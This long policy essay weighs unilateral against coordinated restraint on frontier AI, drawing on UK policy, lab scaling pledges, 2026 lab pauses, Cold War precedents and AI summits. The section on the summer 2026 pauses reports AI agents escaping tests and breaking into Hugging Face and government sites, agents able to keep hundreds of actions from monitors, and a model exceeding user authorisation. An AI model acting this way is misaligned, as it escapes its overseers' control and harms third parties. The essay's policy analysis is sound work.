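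The UK government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill, more than two years after the King's Speech promised one. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. Its main concern was the harm AI can do to people's rights. A law on that subject would bind employers, police forces and public services more than laboratories, and would barely affect the speed of frontier research.

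In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the frontier bill to align with the Trump administration and because they feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. A long dispute over whether developers may train models on copyrighted work slowed legislation further. Competition therefore changed a British commitment, but ministers were mostly competing for American investment.

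American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain in September 2025, when the two governments signed a technology agreement. By December the United States had suspended the agreement because of trade disputes, including one over Britain's digital services tax. Those disputes did not involve AI safety, but British ministers could see that the United States might easily use the agreement as leverage in a dispute that did.

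### What British restraint could change

Britain has little frontier compute, so a British limit on training would do little to slow progress at the frontier. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the world's frontier research took place in Britain and that Parliament stopped all of it. Progress would slow by at most 5%, and by less once Alphabet had moved Google DeepMind's work abroad. Britain would lose well-paid jobs, tax revenue and perhaps some of its best researchers, and the danger would fall only very slightly.

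A rule on selling AI in Britain would apply to American and Chinese companies as well as British ones. A company could comply, launch its models later in Britain, or not launch them there at all. The British market is large enough to justify some paperwork, but probably not to make a company redesign a frontier model or delay it worldwide.

Testing gives Britain more influence for less money. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against misuse, and that some had led to fixes. Those fixes protect users everywhere and do not slow American research enough to help China. But the institute relies on the companies' consent for access. A law could require them to give it, which would help if a company fell out with the government or disliked a result. It might also make companies less open with the institute,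 because they would be dealing with a regulator. The case for such a law is fairly good as long as the institute's staff remain skilled enough that companies want their help anyway.

Britain can also set an example by trying out a rule such as compulsory testing before release, at little strategic risk, and measuring how long the tests delay each model. A two-week delay would weaken the claim that audits make a country lose the race, and a six-month delay would support it. Governments with more at stake would still need a reason to copy the rule. The United States founded its own safety institute at about the same time as Britain, but in 2025 it too dropped "safety" from the name.

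### Laboratory promises that depend on rivals

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped this pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It offered safety roadmaps and regular risk reports instead.

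Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while competitors pressed ahead would not help anyone. Anthropic also said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that some of the strictest safeguards in the old policy were very hard for one company to achieve alone. It added that the US government had turned against regulation, which made the pledge less likely to become a rule for everybody. There was also a financial reason, since a paused company would lose customers and disappoint investors.

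Competition seems to be a real cause here, because it makes most of the other drawbacks worse. But Anthropic's closest competitors are American. A three-month pause would have let OpenAI or Google pull ahead, while the best Chinese laboratories would probably still have been behind. The case supports the general claim that rivalry weakens promises of unilateral restraint, but it is much weaker evidence about rivalry with China.

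OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar conditions in their policies. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall danger of severe harm. Under Google DeepMind's looser framework, the company's adoption of its own measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

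The reasoning behind such clauses works well for misuse, because strict safeguards on one model prevent less harm if criminals can already get help with hacking from a rival's unprotected model. It works badly for loss of control, because a system that escapes its developers adds to the danger even if another has already escaped. The clauses also let one careless company lower the standard for all the others. OpenAI must announce any change, so outsiders should at least find out.

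### The pauses of summer 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work a few months after Anthropic dropped its pledge. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That month Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The table lists the interruptions that followed. *Reinforcement learning* is training in which a model earns rewards for successful actions.

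| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of frontier training | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and some riskier kinds of training | Several weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
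| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date when the news broke on 28 September |

OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their own restricted environments. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and ways to move between systems. OpenAI then repaired the flaws, blocked internet access and resumed training.

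The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within what its users had authorised.

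These decisions count against the strongest form of the race argument, that no competitor can risk stopping. But the laboratories stopped after accidents that had already harmed other companies, when carrying on could have brought lawsuits, investigations and more accidents. Customers would not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so withholding GPT-6.1 Astra may have made commercial sense as well as being cautious. No leading laboratory is yet known to have stopped for months because of a danger that was only forecast, which is the situation the dropped pledge was meant to cover.

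There is no sign that a Chinese laboratory gained from the pauses. The measured lag of open-weight models in hacking was no shorter in October than in July. But the pauses were too short for such figures to settle the matter. OpenAI stopped training twice, for about 25 days in total. If every American laboratory had stopped for that long while China continued at full speed, a lead of six to eight months would have shrunk by a tenth to a seventh. Google, xAI and Meta did not stop, and OpenAI's engineers kept working on other things, so the real loss must have been smaller. Estimates of the lead differ by months depending on the method, so they would not reveal a change this small.

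An American rival could have gained more easily, but a gain of a few weeks would be hard to detect there too. A competitor's model released in September had mostly finished training before OpenAI's agent got online. The delay to GPT-6.1 Astra, if it lasts, may matter more commercially than the pauses.

### The calls to pace the frontier

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. They did not ask their own employers to stop first. To rebut the letter, a critic of unilateral restraint would therefore also have to explain why coordination would fail.

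Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the same institute found evidence for the signatories' claim that AI was moving rapidly towards doing AI research by itself, but thought other parts of the case less clear. In response, they proposed measures meant to be worth taking whether or not a slowdown ever proves necessary. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which they wrote with colleagues, sets out these measures in detail.

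Two months later Dario Amodei went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, so that work on preventing risks has time to catch up. His first reason was that AI had advanced drastically faster since about that summer. Another was that companies were no longer fully in control of what they built, as the attack on Hugging Face had shown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, summarises the plan in three stages:

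1. Independent evaluators work inside the AI companies and check what they do.
2. Laboratories in the United States and other democracies coordinate their pace.
3. Governments agree on some international coordination, eventually including China.

Anthropic committed itself to the first stage alone, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. The leaders had so far offered only the easiest part of the plan, since letting evaluators in does not slow a company much. The second stage would be harder for them and might need the government's permission, because competitors who agree to hold back a product can break competition law.

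Amodei had not always argued this way. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he said the objection that China would jump ahead if American laws slowed the industry was "absolutely correct". He still takes it seriously. Chen reports in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* that Amodei told CBS News the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down. His answer was to combine the slowdown with tighter chip controls and action against distillation, so that American laboratories could wait without falling behind. Anthropic also says that democracies must lead in AI and that their large advantage in compute makes this possible.

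### The replies

Trump rejected the plan, and Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with him. Beijing's *Global Times* called the plan a "Cold War playbook" against China. The critics focused on different parts of the plan. The slowdown would help Chinese laboratories catch up, while the chip controls would hold them back, so whether China gained would depend on which effect was larger.

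Other critics distrust the companies calling for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown could help the company keep its lead. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among those who warn that government intervention might mainly protect established firms. These concerns are a good reason to let a public body set the pace and to write rules that newcomers can meet, but they do not show that the present pace is safe.

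Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Amodei does not explain which capabilities the lead would cover or how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. Anyone who thinks a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger of continuing AI development needs to answer these questions, whether they want to race or to control the pace of development.

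Individuals also accept the argument about rivals. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September that if he slacked off or sabotaged his company's training, other companies' models would still advance and end his career in the same way. In the post, which Zhang (2026) translates in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, he also says that he especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He sees Anthropic as too dangerous an owner to be allowed to win, which is much how Anthropic sees the Chinese government.

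In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project responds to the claim that only a joint slowdown makes sense. It argues that the United States could start with domestic rules and try to extend them abroad later. It adds that American restraint would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from, though the effect would probably be small until they had caught up with what was already public.

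## Earlier cases in which one country held back

The laboratories' pauses in 2026 were too short to show whether a rival would overtake a country that held back. Cases in other fields lasted longer, and their outcomes are known. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, gave up biological weapons in 1969 and limited its funding of stem-cell research in 2001. During the Second World War, by contrast, it raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which had largely given up trying.

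### Embryonic stem cells

In November 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin reported the first isolation of human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any cell type in the body. Extracting them destroyed a human embryo, which many Americans opposed on moral grounds. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on existing cell lines (stocks of cells that renew themselves). Few of those lines were much use for treatments, because mouse cells had contaminated most of them. Scientists could still create new lines with private or state money, but they had to keep that work physically separate from federally funded work. President Barack Obama lifted the limits in March 2009.

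Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much Bush's policy reduced American stem cell research. They counted how often American and foreign scientists cited 16 important early papers on the cells each year until 2007, on the assumption that a paper citing them usually builds on them. Because American science was losing share in many fields anyway, they compared these citations with those of 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. American scientists had pioneered it in the same year, and Bush's policy did not affect it.

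Suppose that foreign citations of the stem-cell papers doubled and American ones rose by only 18%. American citations would then be 1.18/2, or 59%, of what they would have been if they had also doubled. If both groups' citations of the RNA papers doubled, Americans would have kept pace in that field, so the estimated shortfall in stem-cell research would be 41%. These citation numbers are invented, but 41% is the average shortfall that Furman and colleagues found for 2002 to 2007.

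The American shortfall in stem cell research was about 51% in 2001, 59% in 2002 and 2003, and 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Bush announced the policy only in August 2001, and research takes six months or more to reach a journal, so that year's shortfall probably came from earlier uncertainty, when his administration had put grant applications on hold while it decided on a policy. The estimates also compare Americans with foreigners, so part of the shortfall may reflect more work abroad rather than less work in the United States.

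Scientists at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, but those at other American institutions recovered only in part. Rich universities could replace the federal money. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million in donations for it by 2006. Other American scientists worked with foreign partners, and their joint papers fell behind only in 2001.

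*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) counted papers instead of citations and found no significant loss overall. The two results are compatible because scientists published only 42 papers on the cells in the first five years, so an early dip hardly shows in a total of 1,847 papers up to 2010. The table gives each country's share of the papers in both fields.

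| Country | Rules on embryonic stem cells | Share of stem-cell papers | Share of RNA interference papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Limits on federal money | 34% | 34% |
| Britain | Flexible | 8% | 6% |
| China | Flexible | 6% | 13% |
| South Korea | Flexible | 5% | 2% |
| Israel | Flexible | 4% | 1% |
| Singapore | Flexible | 4% | 1% |
| Germany | Restrictive | 4% | 7% |
| Japan | Restrictive | 4% | 10% |

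Britain, where a public regulator licensed the research, came second and did slightly better than in the comparison field. Israel, Singapore and South Korea gained more relative to their size. China also had flexible rules but had less than half its usual share, so permissive rules alone were not enough to put a country ahead. Germany and Japan fell well behind. Countries in their group typically restricted the research itself, not just its public funding. This supports premise 1, that restraint slows a country down, in cases where scientists cannot get around the restraint with other funding. Even the United States lost some ground in making new cell lines, the work Bush had declined to fund.

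### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon announced the end of the American offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969. His officials thought the weapons had little military use, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The army destroyed its stocks by 1972, with journalists watching. Britain, which had already given up its own programme, proposed a treaty. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention, which governments signed in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. It doesn't ban research, and it has no inspection system.

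At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, its leadership approved a huge expansion of its own biological weapons programme (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). The programme grew to between 40 and 50 sites, many of them under a nominally civilian organisation named Biopreparat. Reserve factories could have started producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

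Western governments had grounds for suspicion. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed bad meat. But according to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, outsiders learned the programme's full scale only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. The first of these defections came 14 years after the convention took effect. American and British leaders and diplomats then pressed Moscow about the programme as many as 15 times in 1990 and 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it and denied it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992 and agreed to let foreign inspectors into military laboratories, but talks on how to arrange the visits failed. When Leitenberg wrote in 2014, three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

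The Soviet Union gained little it could use from its biological weapons programme, as far as anyone outside Russia can tell. By 1990 it had tested 13 agents along with the means to deliver them, but its stocks still held only ordinary strains, not the genetically altered ones the expansion was meant to produce. Its bombers could spray the agents or drop them in small bombs over Europe and China, but could not reach the United States beyond Alaska. Soviet leaders also could not threaten anyone with weapons they denied having. Some Soviet officials had argued in the late 1960s that the programme solved no military problem and that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary, according to National Defense University's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

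Russian secrecy makes this judgement less certain. Carus (2014), reviewing the standard history of the Soviet programme, points out that its authors could describe only two weapons and could say almost nothing about how commanders meant to use them. He finds it hard to believe that so large a programme produced so little. The United States did fall behind in biological weapons, but there is no sign that giving up its own made it less safe. It might have been less safe had there been a war in Europe.

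People who oppose an AI pause cite this case because the Soviet Union signed a treaty and cheated. They are right that a secretive state's promise was worth very little when nobody could check it. But the American renunciation was genuine, and it did not convince the Soviet side either. The Soviet health minister visited former American weapons buildings in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in weapons laboratories that the United States was continuing in secret, so they had to as well. Until mid-1971, American agencies had themselves used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a hidden American programme, although Leitenberg concludes that the reports did not affect the Soviet decision.

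Better proof of American honesty might have changed nothing. The National Defense University assumes that the most senior intelligence officers had access to the raw reports and knew that the American programme had ended. Some Soviet biologists also had their own reason to want the work. Their field had suffered badly under Stalin, and Carus describes how they used the army's interest to get money for modern genetics. Inspections would probably not have changed these people's minds, but would have made the Soviet programme much harder to hide.

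### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. The talks stalled over inspections. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the Soviet Union feared inspectors would discover how far it had exaggerated the number of usable weapons it had. A government may therefore refuse inspections to hide weakness, even if it has no plan to cheat.

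The moratorium was informal. At the end of 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing, though it did not. France, which had never joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a guide to its historical records, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was already testing in secret. Moscow announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and began two days later with a 150-kiloton explosion. Two months later it set off the largest bomb in history, at about 50 megatons. Test series on this scale take months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been at work while the moratorium still held.

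President John F. Kennedy and British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan proposed banning only atmospheric tests, which other countries could detect without inspections. Moscow refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. On 5 September, after three Soviet tests, Kennedy ordered American testing to resume underground. The first American test came ten days later. Its yield was only 6 kilotons, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The United States did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962.

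The Soviet Union gained a head start of nearly eight months in testing large bombs, but this does not seem to have mattered much. The United States was able to carry out 96 tests in 1962 because its laboratories and test sites had stayed in working order. It had also gone on building long-range missiles throughout the moratorium, and its advantage in them kept growing. Some American designs were probably delayed, but outsiders cannot easily measure the harm.

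The United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Cuba in October 1962. Nuclear Museum, an American history project, treats the crisis and public fear of radioactive fallout as two of the reasons for a test ban treaty. In June 1963 Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Less than two months later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It allowed underground tests, so the three countries avoided the dispute over inspections and kept developing weapons through underground testing for decades. More than 100 other countries have signed since, but Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* lists France as a major exception, and China did not sign either.

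Of these cases, Kennedy's promise is the clearest example of a conditional first step that led to an agreement. But he gave up little, because his scientists could still test underground and had just finished a large series of tests in the atmosphere.

### The German atomic bomb

Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic weapon. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg and other leading physicists. Germany also controlled uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia, and its army began a uranium project in 1939.

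Early in 1942 the German army concluded that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it handed the work to a civilian research council. Physicists continued small experiments towards a reactor, but their last attempt, in a cave at Haigerloch in early 1945, failed to sustain a chain reaction, and they never came near producing enough material for a bomb. Germany had cut back because of cost and doubt, and ethics had little to do with it. The Americans did not know about the cutback, and they greatly expanded their own project in 1942.

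An American intelligence team named Alsos followed the Allied armies across Europe to find out how close Germany was to building an atomic bomb. In November 1944 it seized papers in Strasbourg which indicated that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. The Manhattan Project did not slow down. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first American test, so a bigger German effort probably would not have produced a bomb in time.

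Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, joined the project because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on building one, he left. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to quit on moral grounds before the bomb was finished. He wrote in 1985 that some colleagues stayed out of curiosity about whether it would work, while others hoped to save American lives in the war against Japan or feared for their careers. He also recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

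The Allies had good reason to start the Manhattan Project. In 1942 their leaders knew little about Germany's work on a bomb, and wrongly assuming that it had stopped could have been disastrous. But by the time evidence showed that Germany was not close to a bomb, the project had acquired other purposes, and only one scientist is known to have left because the original purpose was gone. This makes the project a poor precedent for the plan to race now and use the lead for caution later.

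### The cases beside frontier AI

These four cases can test particular claims, such as the claim that a rival always gains when another country stops, but they cannot show how often restraint fails. They were chosen partly because they are famous, and broken promises attract more attention than kept ones. A longer list might include the implanting of edited embryos, which most countries forbid and which scientists seem to have avoided since the gene-edited babies in China. The four cases also differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate what decided each outcome, and nobody knows what the rivals would have done without the restraint. In two of them the rival was the Soviet Union, whose behavior may be a poor guide to China's.

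| Case | First mover's gain | Ease of detection | Who controls the work | Time to catch up | Danger to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cells | Scientific and commercial | Easy, because scientists publish | Universities and companies, partly on public money | About six years | Slight |
| Biological weapons | Small, on the known evidence | Very hard | The state | Unknown, since the US did not try | Local accidents |
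| Nuclear tests | Moderate | Easy in the air, harder underground | The state | Two weeks to eight months | Fallout |
| Atomic bomb | Very large | Hard in wartime | The state | Four years for the Soviet Union | Slight before others had it |
| Frontier AI | Disputed, perhaps very large | Easy for released models, hard for others | Mostly companies | Months | Possibly loss of control |

Only the atomic bomb offered a gain on the scale that premise 4 assumes. The United States was the sole nuclear power for four years, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The United States did not use that time to dominate its rival, which took control of eastern Europe and built its bomb with the help of spies. People who expect more from superintelligence can reply that AI can speed up AI research, whereas a bomb does not help design the next bomb. That difference is real, and it means that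 the other three cases provide little evidence about giving up something decisive. Nixon, for example, could renounce biological weapons easily because his officials thought they had little value.

Private control also makes AI unlike the three weapons cases. Bush's stem-cell policy worked through federal grants, which frontier AI laboratories don't need, so a similar limit on AI would hardly affect them. A law that stopped companies from training larger models would be closer to the German and Japanese stem-cell rules, and might reduce a country's share of research by as much. Stem-cell researchers responded to limits by finding partners abroad, and AI researchers could do the same, or move, unless the other countries had limits as well.

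A secret AI project would be easier to find than the Soviet biological weapons laboratories if it needed a giant data centre, but its purpose might be just as hard to prove. The Soviet programme Biopreparat hid behind legitimate work on medicines, and a company can train a forbidden model on the same chips it uses for permitted ones. A training run also produces no blast that instruments on another continent could detect, as a bomb test in the atmosphere did.

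The test moratorium is the most encouraging precedent for a country that wants to pause and keep the option of restarting. Laboratories stayed open during the moratorium, as data centres could during an AI pause. But a rival's eight-month head start, which mattered little in 1961 when the United States was far ahead in missiles, would use up roughly the whole American lead in frontier AI.

Fallout and anthrax both harmed people in the countries that made the weapons. Scientists could measure fallout anywhere in the world, voters worried about it, and their governments eventually moved nuclear tests underground. The Soviet government, by contrast, lied about the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk and kept its weapons programme running for over a decade. Danger to a country's own people was not enough by itself to make its government hold back, and an AI accident that a government concealed might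 not be either.

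## The case for international coordination and what governments have agreed

Kennedy gave up little when he promised not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't either, and a treaty followed within two months. People who want international coordination on AI hope for a similar arrangement, in which each state holds back only if the others do.

### Why states might do better together

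Some of the dangers of AI cross borders. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal and several American government sites, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Australia had no say in how OpenAI trained or tested those agents. Loss of control over AI would be a much larger danger that also crosses borders.

A state acting alone tends to take too little care over such dangers, because it bears the whole burden of a precaution and gets only part of the benefit. Suppose there are two states, and a precaution by either one takes 3 units of value from that state and gives each state 2 units of added safety. A state that takes the precaution alone loses 1 unit. If both take it, each gives up 3, gains 4 and ends up 1 better off. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and Britain less than 1%, so a government that counted only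 its own citizens would ignore most of the harm from a disaster that hurt everyone equally. The risk of losing its own population might still lead it to take a good deal of care, but less than the world as a whole would want.

A conditional promise removes most of the risk of going first. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that pauses while its rival races gets the worst payoff, 1. If the United States promised to pause if and only if China did, China could no longer race while the United States paused. China would have to choose between a joint pause, worth 3, and a joint race, worth 2. In the trust dilemma, those payoffs are 4 and 2. If China raced anyway, the United States would race too, and would be no worse off than if it had promised nothing.

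The argument against unilateral restraint therefore doesn't apply to a conditional promise, as long as each side believes the other and can see what it does. Belief is harder to establish in the prisoner's dilemma. Once China had paused, the United States would get a payoff of 4 by breaking its promise and 3 by keeping it, so Chinese leaders would want some penalty for a breach. In the trust dilemma, a state does better by keeping its promise once the other side has stopped, so being able to see this may be enough.

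### Cheating, catching up and being left out

The most common objection is that China would cheat. In a 2026 memo, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Officials who believe this will not trust China to keep an agreement, and they could be right, since the Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons.

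But a cheater has to hide, and hiding usually slows the work. Suppose the United States and China agree to stop when the United States is eight months ahead, but China secretly continues at a quarter of its normal speed. If American intelligence took a year to find the project, China would have closed three months of that gap. Without the agreement, China would have continued openly at full speed, but so would the United States.

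This protection only works for the leader. If the United States cheated, it would pull further ahead from the first day, and China would have no lead to protect it while it found out. China arguably needs checks more than the United States does, even though it is usually Americans who raise the objection. How either side could check is a separate and difficult problem.

Critics also fear that a slower rival would use the delay to catch up, or that the leading companies would use it to lock in their position. Both can happen, but under different kinds of agreement. If the two countries agree on a ceiling at today's American level and China is eight months behind, it can close the gap in eight months at its normal pace. If they both halve their pace instead, China needs 16 months to reach today's American level, and by then the American laboratories have made another eight months' worth of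 progress. The gap is as large as before and takes twice as long to close. Because a ceiling favors the follower and a pace limit favors the leader, any agreement that both would sign probably has to lie between the two, for example a pace limit that ends in a ceiling. Amodei's plan, which added tighter chip controls to a slower pace, was close to what the leader would want, and Beijing's press treated it that way.

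Among companies, the worry is that rules impose fixed costs, so an audit that OpenAI would hardly notice could ruin a start-up. A threshold set by training compute, like the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order, spares small developers, and an expiry date keeps a rule from lasting after the reasons for it are gone. Neither solves the problem completely, because a newcomer that wants to compete at the frontier eventually has to cross the threshold. I think some protection for established firms is a drawback of almost any limit.

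Other countries could object to the United States and China settling the future of a technology that everyone will use. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 drew a similar objection. It recognised five nuclear powers and asked all other countries to give up the bomb in return for help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise of eventual disarmament. India called the treaty discriminatory, refused to join, and later built its own weapons. But a single government can block an agreement that needs everyone's consent, as happened to the Geneva proposal for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Since the United States and China are so far ahead, they could slow the frontier by themselves for a few years and bring others in later. The Gulf states would have to join fairly early, because a laboratory that wanted to escape the limits might rent their data centres.

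### From a hotline to a moratorium

Agreements on AI range from ones that require almost no sacrifice from the signatories to ones that would stop their most valuable research. They also differ in how much each side must disclose to its rival.

| Agreement | What each side promises | What it has to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | To warn the other of serious accidents | That an accident happened, and something of what the system did |
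| Shared testing methods | To measure dangerous abilities in comparable ways | How it tests, though not necessarily the results |
| Limits on particular uses | To keep AI out of certain decisions, such as nuclear launch | Nothing for a bare promise; parts of its military command systems if anyone is to check |
| Limits on training | To stay below a set size, speed or capability | Where its large data centres are and what they are running |
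| Moratorium | To stop frontier training | The same, and evidence that it has no secret project |

A hotline is useful even between enemies. If an American company's AI agents escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake this for an American attack and respond to it as one. Neither government would gain from that mistake, and a hotline would let Washington explain what had happened. Beijing might doubt this explanation, since a state that really had attacked could also call it an accident. American officials might also delay the report or leave things out, because a truthful one would reveal what the system could do and where its developer's security had failed.

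Testing methods are easier to share than test questions. Developers who saw the questions could train their models on them, and good questions about biological weapons are dangerous to share. A government can explain how it scores answers, how many attempts it allows and how it gets past a model's safeguards. Some of this might help a rival get more out of its own models. But two states can't promise to stop at a given level of capability unless they measure capability in the same way, so most stricter agreements would first need an agreement on testing methods.

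Neither a hotline nor shared methods would slow frontier research much, so premise 1, that restraint slows a country's research, is no argument against them. For the same reason, they do little to reduce the danger of hurrying. Supporters hope that small agreements will create the trust for larger ones. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group made this point about farm trade, saying that starting with something easy "can also build more mutual trust". But he was contrasting farm trade with AI and chips, which he thought much harder. Governments that have kept small promises for years may also still break a large one when more is at stake.

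It is also hard to decide when a moratorium should end. The 2025 statement on superintelligence set two conditions for ending one, scientific agreement that the work is safe and strong public support. American and Chinese scientists might disagree about safety, and the two governments would certainly measure public support differently. A fixed-term agreement that both sides could renew would avoid some of these arguments, but it would give each side an expiry date to prepare for.

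### Four summits

Governments have met four times since 2023 in a series of AI summits that Britain started. None of the resulting texts is legally binding or limits the training of AI models.

| Summit | Who signed | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, Britain and China | Russia was not there |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU a ministerial statement | China signed neither |
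| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, India and France | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China | |

The Bletchley Declaration recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It is the best evidence so far that American and Chinese officials can endorse the same description of the danger. The governments present also commissioned a scientific report on AI risks, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. On the second day of the summit, however, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with the leading companies on testing models before release.

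The Seoul summit produced more precise promises. Sixteen companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. One of them, China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), still had no full safety framework by the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's index. By then, several of the American signatories had weakened their promises to pause. In the summit's ministerial statement, governments agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, such as AI that helps someone make a chemical weapon or evades human oversight, but they have not agreed on any since.

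In Paris the French hosts put more weight on investment, access and the environment. A British spokesperson said that the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Britain denied that it was following the United States. The American objection, as Vance put it in his speech, was that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also warned other countries against working with authoritarian governments on AI. Britain's stated concern about security weakens the common summary that both countries had turned against safety together, though its explanation was also convenient for a government that wanted good relations with Trump.

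All three countries signed again in New Delhi. The declaration is mainly about spreading the benefits of AI and relies on voluntary cooperation. During the summit, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. That position was compatible with signing because the declaration required so little.

### The United Nations and a Chinese proposal

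In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus. The United States drafted the one on safe and trustworthy systems, and China drafted the one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to report on the evidence every year. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with sessions in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's remit excludes military AI. When the assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach by the UN. The panel can establish facts that rival states accept, which would help with any later agreement, but it has no power to inspect laboratories or limit their work.

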